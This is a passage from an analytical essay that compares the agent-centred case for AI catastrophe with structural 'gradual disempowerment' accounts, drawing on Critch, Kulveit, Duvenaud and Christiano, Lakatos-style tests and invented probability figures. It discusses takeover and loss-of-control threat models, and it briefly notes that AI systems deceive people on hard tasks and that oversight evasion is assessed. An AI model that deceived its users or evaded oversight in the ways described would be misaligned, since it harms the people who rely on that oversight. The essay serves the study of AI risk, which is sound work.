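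The routes may also not be independent. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment, until machines do much of the army's work and people have weaker ties to the state, followed by a sudden loss of power such as a coup. In that case, some catastrophes would belong to both routes. Critch defines his two routes so that they can't both happen. The table covers these possibilities, using the same starting figure of 10% for each route.

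| Assumption | Structural route after the good news | At least one catastrophe, before | At least one catastrophe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no side effects | 10% | 19% | 12% |
| Firms adopt aligned AI faster | 15% | 19% | 16.8% |
| Aligned AI gives good warnings | 5% | 19% | 7.1% |
| Half the structural catastrophes also involve misaligned agents | 6.5% | 15% | 7.6% |
| The routes can't both happen | 10.9% | 20% | 13% |
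| One hypothesis | Not separate | 19% | 4.5% |

The 15% and 5% for the side effects are invented too. If faster adoption pushed the structural risk above about 17%, solving alignment would leave humanity in more danger.

The two rows about overlap show that the structural estimate can change even if aligned AI has no effect on the structural process. If the two kinds of failure can occur together, the estimate falls, because some of the worlds that good news about alignment makes unlikely contain both. If they exclude each other, the estimate rises slightly, because people who escape one danger remain exposed to the other.

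This last effect is large with Critch's figures in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which are 35% for an early loss of control, 50% for gradual extinction and 15% for survival. Applying the same factor of five cuts the early loss of control to about 10% but raises gradual extinction to 69%, so the total chance of extinction falls only from 85% to 79%. Someone who accepted Critch's starting figures would therefore have little reason to worry less about extinction after learning that alignment was solved.

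### Was the structural case a rescue?

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI assistants have mostly understood ordinary requests and tried to carry them out. Many older stories about AI catastrophe involved a machine that took its instructions literally. A sceptic might therefore suspect that people who had lost the argument about alignment turned to one in which alignment doesn't matter. If so, the structural case would be, in Lakatos's terms, an ad hoc addition to a degenerating research programme.

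The dates don't fit, because Alexander's essays, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and Critch's first scenarios all came out before ChatGPT, and Bostrom described a slow "whimper" in 2002. Critch recalls that he started working on the control of AI in 2012 and researched it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015 and 2016. He changed his focus because he concluded around then that multipolar risks would be even more neglected than unipolar ones, since they are harder to turn into concrete research problems. He studied them first through the game theory of programs that can read one another's code, then in video games with caretaking relationships, and finally through a healthcare company. This recollection is from 2024 and could be tidier than the events, but the 2021 post supports it.

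The suspicion is more plausible about the argument's timing and the attention it received. Kulveit and colleagues published it only in 2025, when obedient assistants were already in wide use, and its claim that aligning individual systems isn't enough made it unusually interesting to people who had become less worried about alignment. The idea may have become popular because it was convenient, even if it is older than the paper.

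One can check for this in a person's estimates. In the example above, somebody who believed the good news should lower their combined estimate from 19% to 12%. If they kept it at 19% by raising the structural route to about 17%, they would need a reason for the increase, such as faster adoption, or they would be protecting a conclusion. Critch's published figures don't show this pattern, since he gave both routes a higher chance in 2024 than in 2021, although the events he was estimating had changed somewhat.

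A rescue also makes sense only if the agent-centred argument has failed, and its results so far are mixed. Systems interpret everyday instructions better than many people expected, which counts against the crudest stories about machines that take them too literally. They also deceive people on hard tasks, which defenders of the argument predicted. Nobody has yet built the kind of system the argument is mainly about, one that outperforms the best humans at everything that confers power.

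Some critics object that the older argument couldn't have failed. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a canonical case and complains that it lacks the evidence to support its title. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make them wrong. But their charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that a new argument was brought in to rescue the old one. If no evidence can count against the older argument, then language models didn't refute it. A critic could hold both views by saying that the evidence went against the argument and its supporters refused to notice, but then those supporters would have had no need for a new argument.

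Lakatos would also ask whether the structural accounts predict anything that the agent-centred argument doesn't, and they do. Duvenaud expects that once states no longer need their citizens' work, those that give citizens a meaningful part in government will be at a competitive disadvantage. He expects people who live on a government payment to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a bigger payment will be their only way to get richer. He thinks this will give governments a reason to sideline them. He also thinks governments may keep fully obedient AI for themselves and allow everyone else only limited versions that won't help organise effective protests.

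These predictions are risky because history could easily go the other way. Democracies might outgrow dictatorships after automation, as they often did before it, which would count against Duvenaud's argument but not against Yudkowsky and Soares's. None of the predictions has come true yet, so the structural case isn't progressive by Lakatos's standard, which also requires some predictions to succeed. But the case included claims of its own from the start, which a mere patch wouldn't need.

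### Can anyone show that a gradual process isn't happening?

Supporters of a gradual account can always explain away contrary evidence by saying that the process has only just begun. Duvenaud's long comfortable stage already allows for rising wages, and a defender could call any victory by voters a small one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people had already ceded authority. If so, failing to observe a loss of control would not show that none was occurring.

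This is a weakness, but it doesn't make the argument worthless. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomism. For most of the theory's history, its supporters said that atoms were far too small for anyone to detect, so nobody could refute it. People were right to worry about that, but it would have been a mistake to class atoms with the spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism. The essay argues that the strength of the evidence matters more than whether a theory can be refuted. The evidence for gradual disempowerment is still thin, so this defence is a reason not to dismiss the argument, but it doesn't make the argument probable.

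The better answer is to say in advance what would count against the claim. That requires a baseline, because people's control is already limited. In a democracy today, a majority of citizens can't reliably force one company to switch off one data centre, since courts and procedures protect the company. A failure to do so in 2040 would therefore be evidence only if such failures had become more common. The result also depends on whose influence is measured. The agency score in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, so a country ruled by six billionaires might score well or badly.

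Attempts to take decisions back are a good source of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such attempts succeed half the time if people still have real influence and a fifth of the time if gradual disempowerment is well under way. Researchers follow ten attempts, and five succeed. The chance of exactly five successes is about 24.6% if people still have real influence and 2.6% if disempowerment is well under way, a ratio of roughly nine to one. This result would lower a 10% probability of disempowerment to about 1.2%.

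Real cases would be messier, because governments tend to attempt reversals they expect to achieve, and one success may encourage the next. Researchers would have to record every serious proposal, including those politicians abandoned early. They would also need attempts that went against the interests of powerful firms or ministries, because withdrawing an unpopular chatbot proves little.

Some versions of the argument are easier to refute than others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes disempowerment mainly to institutions that attend to conspicuous but minor problems and come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. It argues that neither better management of attention nor procedures for contesting decisions could fix this. That version would be wrong if a government that relied heavily on AI let citizens appeal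 to humans, and citizens kept winning those appeals for years. Kulveit and colleagues' account could survive the same result, because they could point to another mechanism. This makes their account more robust and harder to test.

A deadline is also necessary. None of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims has a date, and a calendar date would be a poor choice because the process depends on machines replacing people. The waiting period should start when AI can do most jobs in a country more cheaply than people can. Its length depends on d, the yearly growth that people give up by keeping humans in charge. If d is 10 percentage points, a cautious country would lose three-quarters of its position relative to its rivals in about 14 years. If d is 1 point, it would lose only 13% in that time, and we would learn very little from a quiet decade and a half. Anyone who makes the argument should therefore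 commit to a rough value of d, which nobody has yet done.

Short time series of other measures can't replace this. In the ratings data from *Who's in Charge?*, the share of conversations with a moderately vulnerable user rose to about 4% by November 2025, but that share doesn't measure influence over institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests methods like time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, but says the concept first needs a clear formal framework to define it.

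Thirty calm years wouldn't refute Jedlička's opposite forecast either, because he allows for a long quiet period before any revolt.

Critch's forecast is easier to prove wrong than most because he gives dates. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before the end of 2029, places most of the gradual danger between 2030 and 2040, and names the potential elimination of the healthcare industry in the 2030s as a problem to prepare for. If AGI arrives on his schedule and hospitals, farms and schools provide as much per person in 2040 as they do now, with people still running them, his 50% estimate was far too high. The test should measure what these sectors provide rather than their share of the economy, because farming has shrunk to around 1% of American output and Americans have plenty to eat.

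## Third test: compare the work each case calls for

If Critch's dates are roughly right, researchers have only a few years to choose what to work on. The guidance test compares what they would choose if they accepted the agent-centred argument with what they would choose if they accepted a structural account. Critch had already described the options with David Krueger, who later co-wrote the gradual disempowerment argument.

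### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to systems. They sort the cases by how many people delegate and how many systems do the work, always naming the people first. Suppose some farmers use AI to pump water from the aquifer under their land:

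| Kind of delegation | Example | Who treats it as urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One farmer has one system that runs her pump | Supporters of the agent-centred argument |
| Single/multi | One farmer has a dozen systems for pumping, planting and selling | Supporters of the agent-centred argument, if the systems might work together against her |
| Multi/single | The whole village shares one system that allots the water | Neither side's main concern |
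| Multi/multi | Every farmer has her own system, and all of them pump from the same aquifer | Supporters of the structural accounts |

In the last case the aquifer can run dry even though every system does what its farmer asks. Critch's Production Web and Flash War are both multi/multi stories.

Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful single/single system wouldn't stay that way for long. Outsiders would demand a share of control, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators could also sell copies for profit, and rival laboratories would try to build their own. A researcher who solved only the first case would therefore soon have to deal with the fourth.

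The grid fits gradual disempowerment less well than it fits Critch's stories. An institution counts as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, and Critch and Krueger leave open when that is so. If a pension fund counts as one person, the fund and its one obedient AI are a single/single case. But Kulveit worries that the fund may no longer serve its savers, and counting it as one person hides that problem.

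The two kinds of research also depend on each other. Critch and Krueger call alignment the first and simplest prerequisite, because people who can't direct one system are very unlikely to manage many. But they think a breakthrough on single/single delegation could do harm if it came alone. Researchers working on the multi/multi case would learn from it, but companies might release the new systems before anyone understood how those systems would interact.

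### Remedies for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure how much influence people have. They suggest, for example, that statisticians report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Under today's accounting, statisticians would count an AI's earnings as income from capital, whether a rich shareholder or the AI itself decided how to spend them. Measuring influence is difficult because, for many of these systems, researchers have no outside reference point for judging how well the systems serve people.

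The second is to limit AI's influence, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or banning AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. Each rule means giving up something valuable, and the more it requires giving up, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the countries with the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least power.

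The third is to strengthen human influence, for example through AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep pace with other AI systems. But giving individuals more influence isn't always safer. Kulveit and colleagues are unsure that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, since it would expose the state more directly to any changes in the culture.

The fourth is to align whole systems of people and machines. They propose a field of basic research called "ecosystem alignment", which would draw on ecology, economics and the study of complex systems. The field has no method yet. They admit that nobody has a compelling picture of a society that uses very capable AI and still leaves people with real influence, or a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

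Only the case of the AI delegates clearly requires progress on the agent-centred problem. Researchers could work on the other three for years without learning how to give a single AI system the right goals.

### What Critch recommended, and what he did

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls the problem one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. He wanted more safety researchers to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers in that field already study tragedies of the commons like the farmers' aquifer. He complained that hardly anyone who thought technically about extinction did the same for such group processes.

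He told Kosoy, who had questioned the need for a new kind of research, that he was recommending existing subjects, such as fairness and transparency, that people worried about extinction had neglected. He also said he wouldn't call any of them alignment research.

By 2024 Critch's work had moved much further from alignment. The Foresight Institute profile *Andrew Critch* describes him as full-time chief executive of Encultured AI, which now does business as HealthcareAgents, and says he spends about a day a week at Berkeley. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he says he wants "regulatory capture on the part of humanity". Regulatory capture normally means that an industry controls its own regulators. Critch wants industries that look after human bodies to be rich and influential, because they have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive. He also wants them to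 gain enough from AI over about five years for people to keep pace with machines.

A reader of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* didn't understand how encouraging such industries would work in practice. The doubt is reasonable because a hospital company needs patients who can pay. If people lose their incomes, the company will depend on whoever pays for their care, and so may its lobbying power.

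The plan is relevant to this test whether or not it is a good one. A healthcare lobby would be no use against a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so someone who accepted only the agent-centred argument would have no reason to build one.

### Six interventions

| Intervention | Under the agent-centred argument | Under the structural accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better intent alignment | Essential | Necessary, but may speed up the handover to AI | Both want it, with some conflict |
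| Interpretability | Valuable | Of little direct use | Mainly one wants it |
| Required human decision-makers | Useful until people can trust the systems | Useful indefinitely | Agreement at first, then conflict |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Of little use | Useful, with side effects | Mainly one wants it |
| AI delegates for citizens | Dangerous until the delegates are aligned | Useful | Conflict until alignment is solved |
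| A slowdown | Time to repair the systems | Time to repair institutions | Both want it, for different lengths of time |

Better intent alignment is the whole aim of the agent-centred case but only a first step in the case without a misaligned agent. Critch and Krueger list ways it could backfire. Competing developers might become more willing to release powerful systems, and people who leave everything to reliable assistants might lose skills. A method that works on weak systems might also create false confidence about strong ones, a worry the agent-centred side shares.

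Interpretability means inspecting the inner workings of an AI system or explaining its decisions. It could let developers find a hidden goal before they release a system. Critch and Krueger warn that engineers might use the same tools to build much more complex systems, including ones the tools can't explain. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI systems and their outputs to be understandable, but their aim is for people to still be able to navigate law and science unaided. An AI with no hidden goal could still draft a tax code that no citizen can follow.

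Both sides have reason to support a rule that requires human decision-makers. A person who must approve each action can stop a misaligned system, and an institution that needs people's approval has a reason to listen to them. But the rule requires more staff as the number of decisions grows. If an official spends one minute on each, a million decisions a day would take more than 2,000 officials working eight-hour shifts. A company or ministry under pressure would be tempted to cut the minute to a second, and the rule would then protect nobody.

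Taxes on AI revenue would do almost nothing about a system with the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues want to use the money to support people's incomes and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Suppose a job brings in $100,000 a year, a worker costs $50,000 and an AI system costs $20,000. A 30% tax on revenue from the AI's work would make the two equally profitable for the employer. If the AI's cost fell to $2,000, the tax would have to be 48%, and an employer could save $48,000 a year by passing off AI work as human. The tax would also make the state depend on AI companies for revenue, so this remedy conflicts with another part of the structural case.

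AI delegates are the clearest example of a structural remedy that needs the agent-centred work first. Giving every citizen a delegate with authority to negotiate would help if the delegates were faithful, but otherwise it would give millions of misaligned systems the access they needed to cause harm.

Both sides can support a slowdown but would end it at different times. Someone who accepts only the agent-centred argument could lift it once researchers had shown the systems were safe. Duvenaud wants better governance, forecasting and coordination in place before people lose their practical power, and reforming a constitution may take far longer than repairing a training method. A pause of a few weeks might be enough to fix a fault in one company's safeguards, but it would be too short to reform institutions.

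### Should people hand over control to aligned AI?

The sharpest conflict begins once AI is aligned. The critic who asked how Trump, Xi and the heads of AI companies could lose their power thinks that refusing to hand over decisions might then be a grave mistake. The critic's reasons are that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might do better on all counts. On this view, people who insisted on deciding everything themselves would be like a household that let a ten-year-old make its biggest decisions, and they could get more of what they wanted by delegating.

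Refusing to replace human judges with AI could do a lot of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human judges get 10% of benefit appeals wrong and an aligned AI gets 1% wrong. In a country with 100,000 appeals a year, keeping human judges would mean 9,000 more wrong decisions a year, many of them about people with very little money.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept those figures and still object. Human officials can refuse an order, and a state that needs them can't ignore them completely. An AI judge that faithfully served the ministry would apply a cruel new rule as accurately as it had applied the old one. Keeping human judges then means accepting the 9,000 wrong decisions to guard against such a rule, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the rule is.

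Part of the disagreement goes away if people hand over the work but keep the right to take it back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate still has some control if they can change surgeons. The critic expects that aligned AI, formal authority and human wealth will be enough to keep decisions in people's interests, even if people do almost none of the work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that formal authority would mean much by then, because they argue it has always depended partly on people's work. No society has yet tested whether people can keep a real right to revoke decisions once nobody needs their work.

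### Can the work wait?

The same critic thinks work on gradual disempowerment could wait. An AI takeover, or a coup by people using AI, may become clear only when it is too late to resist, so work on those dangers is urgent. A slow process would give people time to see what was going wrong, and powerful AI could help them fix it. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were losing everything.

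Critch and Krueger had set out both sides of this question five years earlier. The optimists' best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The pessimists can point to 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden stock market crash. Critch and Krueger don't predict which example is the better guide, but they conclude that it would be wise to solve the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world is unstable enough to need the solutions.

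The structural reply, which Kulveit and colleagues also give to hopes of resistance, is that the slow process weakens people's ability to respond. This makes the critic's last point the weakest, since people who have lost everything have a strong motive to act but may have no means. The ozone example is also less reassuring than it looks, because the governments that signed the treaty could still make chemical companies obey it.

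A simple model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose the chance of a successful response is people's understanding of the problem multiplied by their remaining leverage. Over ten years, understanding rises steadily from 0 to 1 while leverage falls steadily from 1 to 0.

- If leverage takes 20 years to disappear, the best time to act is year 10, with a 50% chance of success.
- If it takes 10 years, the best time is year 5, and the chance is only 25%.

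If early research raises initial understanding from 0 to 0.3, the best chance of success becomes 65% in the slow case, at year 7, and about 42% in the fast case, between years 3 and 4. The critic may be right that people shouldn't act at once, since in every version they do better by waiting to learn more. But postponing the research lowers the chance of success in both cases. The model leaves out help from AI, which could make understanding rise much faster. That would strengthen the critic's argument, as long as the AI was willing to help the people losing influence.

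### Where one more researcher would help most

Christiano and Shah argued in 2021 that even someone who took Critch's stories seriously should usually prefer to work on intent alignment. Christiano's reason was that firms in the stories accept systems that are less aligned because they are more capable, so making aligned systems cheaper and better would reduce what firms give up by using them. He thought cooperation was worth improving too, but as one of many general abilities that help people deal with problems and also bring on new ones sooner. He expected bargaining between reasonably aligned AI systems to be much like bargaining between people, so he would rather study how existing institutions cooperate than train groups of simulated agents.

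Shah guessed that, other things being equal, technical researchers would do more good at that time by working on intent alignment. But he thought that for any one person, which subject interested them more mattered more than this difference.

His view that the Production Web needs both failures implies that their probabilities multiply. If the chance of serious misalignment is 40% and the chance that coordination then fails is 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Cutting either figure by a quarter lowers that to 15%, so it is better to work on whichever is easier to cut. But if some catastrophes need only a failure of coordination, as Kulveit believes, work on coordination makes those less likely too, and alignment work may not.

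Kosoy raised a different objection to Critch's priorities. If researchers solved alignment for one system and one user, people could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative successors. Much of the multi/multi work might then be unnecessary, though she thought the question needed more research.

Critch replied to Christiano that companies deploy a system as soon as it is reliable enough to give them an advantage over their rivals. Suppose reliability is 50 on some scale and rises by 5 points a year, and companies deploy at 70, which takes four years. If better alignment research doubles the pace, they deploy after two years, with systems no more reliable than before. If rules for how the systems should deal with one another take three years to develop, they now arrive a year after deployment. But if the date of deployment depends on something else, such as the supply of chips,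 and stays at four years, the same research gives companies systems that score 90 by then, and Christiano is right. Critch and Christiano left the point unresolved, partly because much of the relevant information about companies' plans is confidential.

Critch said he wasn't asking Christiano to give up alignment, and that solving the problem would take both good alignment and good cooperation. Duvenaud told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of control is still massively underfunded, and that the question of how to align a civilisation is even more neglected, though much harder to make progress on.

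This agreement can make the two cases look more alike than they are. Critch and Krueger put both kinds of research into one agenda, but they called it at best a hedged portfolio and warned that the reasons for some parts might directly conflict with the reasons for others. Two people might sign the same petition for a slowdown, but if someone proved that AI systems were aligned, one would want to end the slowdown while the other might think it had become more important.

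## One programme, two programmes, or one built into the other

The three tests gave mixed results. Most structural accounts still hold in some form if AI systems are obedient, most of the evidence bears on only one side, and the recommended work overlaps in places and conflicts in others. One could argue from these results that the agent-centred argument and the structural accounts are one research programme, that they are two, or that part of one is built into the other.

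### One core

The best case for a single programme requires moving the misaligned agent from the hard core to the protective belt. The core would then be the claim that people lose the future by delegating to optimisers that are not tied to their interests. An optimiser is anything that reliably pushes the world towards some result, such as an AI system with the wrong goal, a firm chasing subscribers, or an arms race. Supporters could revise their views about which of these does the damage, and how fast, without giving up the core.

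This fits the history well. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described both a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and training that produces systems which try to expand their own influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the essay among the forerunners of gradual disempowerment. For their claim that AI may pursue bad rewards more effectively than people did, they cite *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell's book about AI systems with badly specified objectives. Critch reports that Russell thinks a technological society as a whole has to solve the problem of learning what people want.

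The stories can also be hard to tell apart. A week after Critch published the Production Web, Christiano published his own failure story and called it an alignment failure. Shah thought the two were quite similar, although Critch's emphasised failed coordination and Christiano's emphasised failed intent alignment. One commenter on Critch's post called the difference semantic.

Supporters of a single programme could use it to guide research by asking what ties a powerful process to people's interests and whether that tie will hold as the process gets stronger. Training ties an AI system to those interests, while the need for workers and customers ties a firm to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe their task in a similar way, as aligning several complex systems instead of "merely(!)" aligning one powerful AI.

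But this core also describes a good deal of history without any AI. In 1770 the East India Company kept collecting land tax in Bengal during a famine that killed a large part of the population, and it held power in India until 1858. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dominic Leggett's argument that corporate capitalism is already misaligned with human flourishing, and that where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a company to harm people if this benefits its shareholders. If the core is about delegation to bodies like these, AI is only the most recent example of it.

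Supporters could narrow the core to optimisers that also don't need people. This would exclude the East India Company, which needed soldiers and taxpayers, but still cover a rogue superintelligence and a fully automated economy. The narrower core is an improvement, but the two sides would still believe it for different reasons. One side believes it because training can give AI systems goals that nobody chose, and the other because institutions treat people well only while they need them. Either reason could be wrong without weakening the other.

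"The bridge will fall because something that holds it up will give way" is also true of both rust and scour, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether to buy paint or hire divers. The single core is roughly a shorter way of stating the two old cores joined by "or".

It also hides a practical disagreement. One reader of Critch's post suggested that the value of his approach depends on whether constant vigilance can work. If AI systems are only slightly misaligned, people might keep them safe indefinitely through oversight, good institutions and weaker competition. In Christiano's story, this works for a while and then fails catastrophically. People will want to build institutions if they expect vigilance to succeed, and to fix the systems themselves if they expect it to fail.

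### Two cores

The case for two programmes is clearest in a scenario without artificial goals. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines software copies of human minds working in an economy too fast for ordinary people to compete in. Competition fills this economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Every worker started with a human mind and human goals, yet ordinary people still become marginal to the economy.

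The same is true of much of the literature behind gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues draw on political scientists who argue that competition between states strongly affects how far they support human flourishing, so that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether AI could multiply so fast that people could no longer afford basic necessities and might then be too weak to protect their property. Neither claim depends on the idea of instrumental convergence.

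Critch took ideas from sociology, including the concept of a "field", a social arena whose structure explains people's behaviour better than free choice or chance does. He also drew on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which popularised the idea that tightly coupled systems are prone to failure. Researchers who study AI systems' goals mostly come from computer science and philosophy, so they propose different remedies.

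Two later reviewers of Critch's post disagreed about its importance, but both treated its subject as separate from the problem of misaligned agents. One had everyone he mentored on alignment study the post, because it made clear that catastrophe doesn't require an agent that takes over the world. The other agreed that some important problems have nothing to do with agency, but thought the biggest ones do and that the post distracted from them.

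One problem with this answer is that the structural accounts are much less convincing if AI systems are both fully intent-aligned and wise, since such systems would warn people and help them negotiate a way out. A danger with its own cause shouldn't depend so heavily on whether another research programme succeeds.

That objection depends heavily on the word "wise", though. A loyal system can still be bad at forecasting or bargaining, and in one commenter's version of Flash War, bad bargaining by mostly faithful systems leads to the catastrophe. Faithful, wise advisers would also help to prevent famines and bank runs, but that doesn't make famine prevention part of AI alignment. The comparison isn't perfect, because AI helps to cause the danger in the structural accounts and doesn't cause most famines. But it does show that two problems aren't necessarily the same just because good AI would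 fix both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a structural catastrophe is 12% if AI systems are slightly disloyal, 10% if they are loyal but no wiser than today's managers, and 3% if they are loyal and wise. Loyalty alone then makes little difference, and it would be reasonable to speak of two programmes. If the figures were instead 12%, 3% and 2%, loyalty alone would remove most of the risk, and the structural account would mostly be a branch of the agent-centred argument. Nobody has estimates good enough to choose between these cases.

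### Competition in both arguments

The third answer depends on separating two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The weak structural claim is that competition leads people to deploy AI systems that they would otherwise hold back or supervise closely.
- The strong structural claim is that people lose control of their future through competition and their own uselessness to institutions, even if every AI system does what its principal wants.

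Shulman rejects most of the strong claim but accepts the weak one. He wrote that competitive pressures are "the main reason" people would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. In a world of a few giant countries and companies, he thought, one party might skip the work of alignment and release rogue systems that outcompete everyone else's, or a failure might start in the software of one leading company or alliance and spread. He expected the more important coordination problems to come early, between the people developing the technology.

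The weak claim helps explain why anyone would switch on a dangerous system, but the agent-centred argument doesn't depend on it. An overconfident laboratory with no rivals could also deploy a misaligned system, so competition belongs in the protective belt of that argument. In the Production Web, competition belongs in the core, because without it the firms have no reason to keep automating.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an example from the research group AI Impacts in which a man called Bob can have a great business if he lets the values of a newly created AI determine the future. Bob and the AI both prefer this, but everyone else is worse off. According to the passage, this outcome requires both that Bob is a misuser and that the AI is misaligned. Critch nevertheless introduces it as a case of aligned systems that do what their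 users want. The example fits the weak structural claim better than the strong one, because Bob's incentives explain why he lets a misaligned system's values determine the future.

Both sides can easily misuse this third answer. A supporter of the agent-centred argument can say that their argument already allows for competition and then ignore the strong claim. A structural writer can retreat to the weak claim when challenged and return to the strong one afterwards. Evidence that firms are rushing to adopt AI supports only the weak claim, so the strong one needs a further argument about what happens when the systems are faithful.

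The relation can also run the other way, because gradual disempowerment may be the first stage of a takeover by a misaligned system. Anyone who says that one programme is built into the other therefore needs to explain which claim is used in which argument, and how.

### Grafting, and a closer comparison

The two bodies of work seem to fit Lakatos's description of grafted programmes well. The structural accounts developed among people who worried about misaligned agents, and they apply the existing term "alignment" to economies and states, somewhat as Bohr kept classical mechanics for the electron's motion within an orbit. The older and newer work also give partly conflicting advice.

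The comparison fails because grafting, by definition, involves two inconsistent theories. Bohr's atom contradicted the electrodynamics it grew from, but misaligned agents could be a serious danger in the same world where people slowly lose influence to obedient AI. The actual disagreement is over whether aligning each system would be enough to make people safe. Carlsmith doesn't claim that it would in any of his six premises, so he could accept that it wouldn't and keep his whole argument.

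Bohr also grafted his programme onto an enormously successful theory, which gave him results to aim at in the classical limit. The agent-centred argument is itself a forecast, so it can give the structural accounts vocabulary and readers but not confirmed predictions. Lakatos expected that as a grafted programme grew stronger, its supporters would try to replace the host programme, but better evidence for gradual disempowerment would not be a reason to stop worrying about deception by AI systems.

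Newton's dealings with Flamsteed are a closer match. Newton needed a theory of how the atmosphere bends light in order to correct Flamsteed's observations, so that theory was part of the protective belt of his theory of gravity. Optics was also a subject of its own, in which Newton and Huygens had rival programmes. Competition could likewise be both a supporting assumption in the agent-centred argument and the central subject of another programme. If so, a better understanding of competition would help both programmes without making them one.

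### How researchers and official reports file the accounts

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. They wrote to 135 people and 75 replied. They asked each to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

- a single hostile superintelligence;
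- many systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking (the second part of Christiano's essay);
- AI that pursues easily measured goals instead of what people care about (the first part);
- a war that AI makes worse; and
- deliberate misuse.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

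Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted the first three of their five scenarios as cases of misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%. That total depends on how they classified the third scenario, which concerns easily measured goals. In it, people permanently lose some influence over the future, much as they do in gradual disempowerment. The mean for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%, so the three together average about half. Classifying the scenario about easily measured goals as structural would lower the misaligned share to about a third, with no change in the responses.

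The survey came before Critch's scenarios and the gradual disempowerment paper, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believe now. It does show that researchers were already considering scenarios other than a single superintelligence. Since starting in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely that scenario was, possibly because they had come to think something else would happen first.

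More recent documents disagree with one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks. Douglas, Duvenaud and Kasirzadeh, who all developed structural accounts, belong to the writing group, but that doesn't mean they endorse this arrangement, because the report carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of any particular contributor.

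*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places gradual disempowerment under loss of control, which includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively ceding it. Most of the assessment it proposes is of the systems themselves. Researchers would measure abilities such as evading oversight, gaining money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks, and how often systems use them. For gradual disempowerment, it instead recommends studying how the process works and discussing how people can keep meaningful control of institutions.

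*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two of its six risks, each with its own pathway. It includes sudden loss of control because leading AI companies already test for the abilities it requires. It includes gradual loss of control because that risk combines features such as intent and the number of agents in a distinct way, and because more people now regard it as a credible threat. The author also reviews earlier classifications and finds their categories fairly subjective. One classification sorts risks by who acts and includes a "no agency" option.

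How people classify two arguments can't settle whether the arguments share a core, because people classify things for a purpose. Hospitals treat brain clots and brain bleeds in the same stroke unit because the symptoms are similar and both need a quick scan, but a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. Loss of control is likewise a category of outcomes, and a government may reasonably want one team to watch for it whatever the cause.

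Still, the classifications show that well-informed people have found it useful to separate the accounts for some purposes and combine them for others, which would be odd if either the one-programme or the two-programme answer were obvious. They can also affect which risks a company addresses. If it tests only for the risks that its capability assessments cover, it will look for a system that could break out, and no department will be responsible for a slow loss of human influence.

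### The three answers applied to each account

The accounts don't all fit the same answer, and the table gives the best fit for each.

| Account | As one programme | As two programmes | As one built into the other | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
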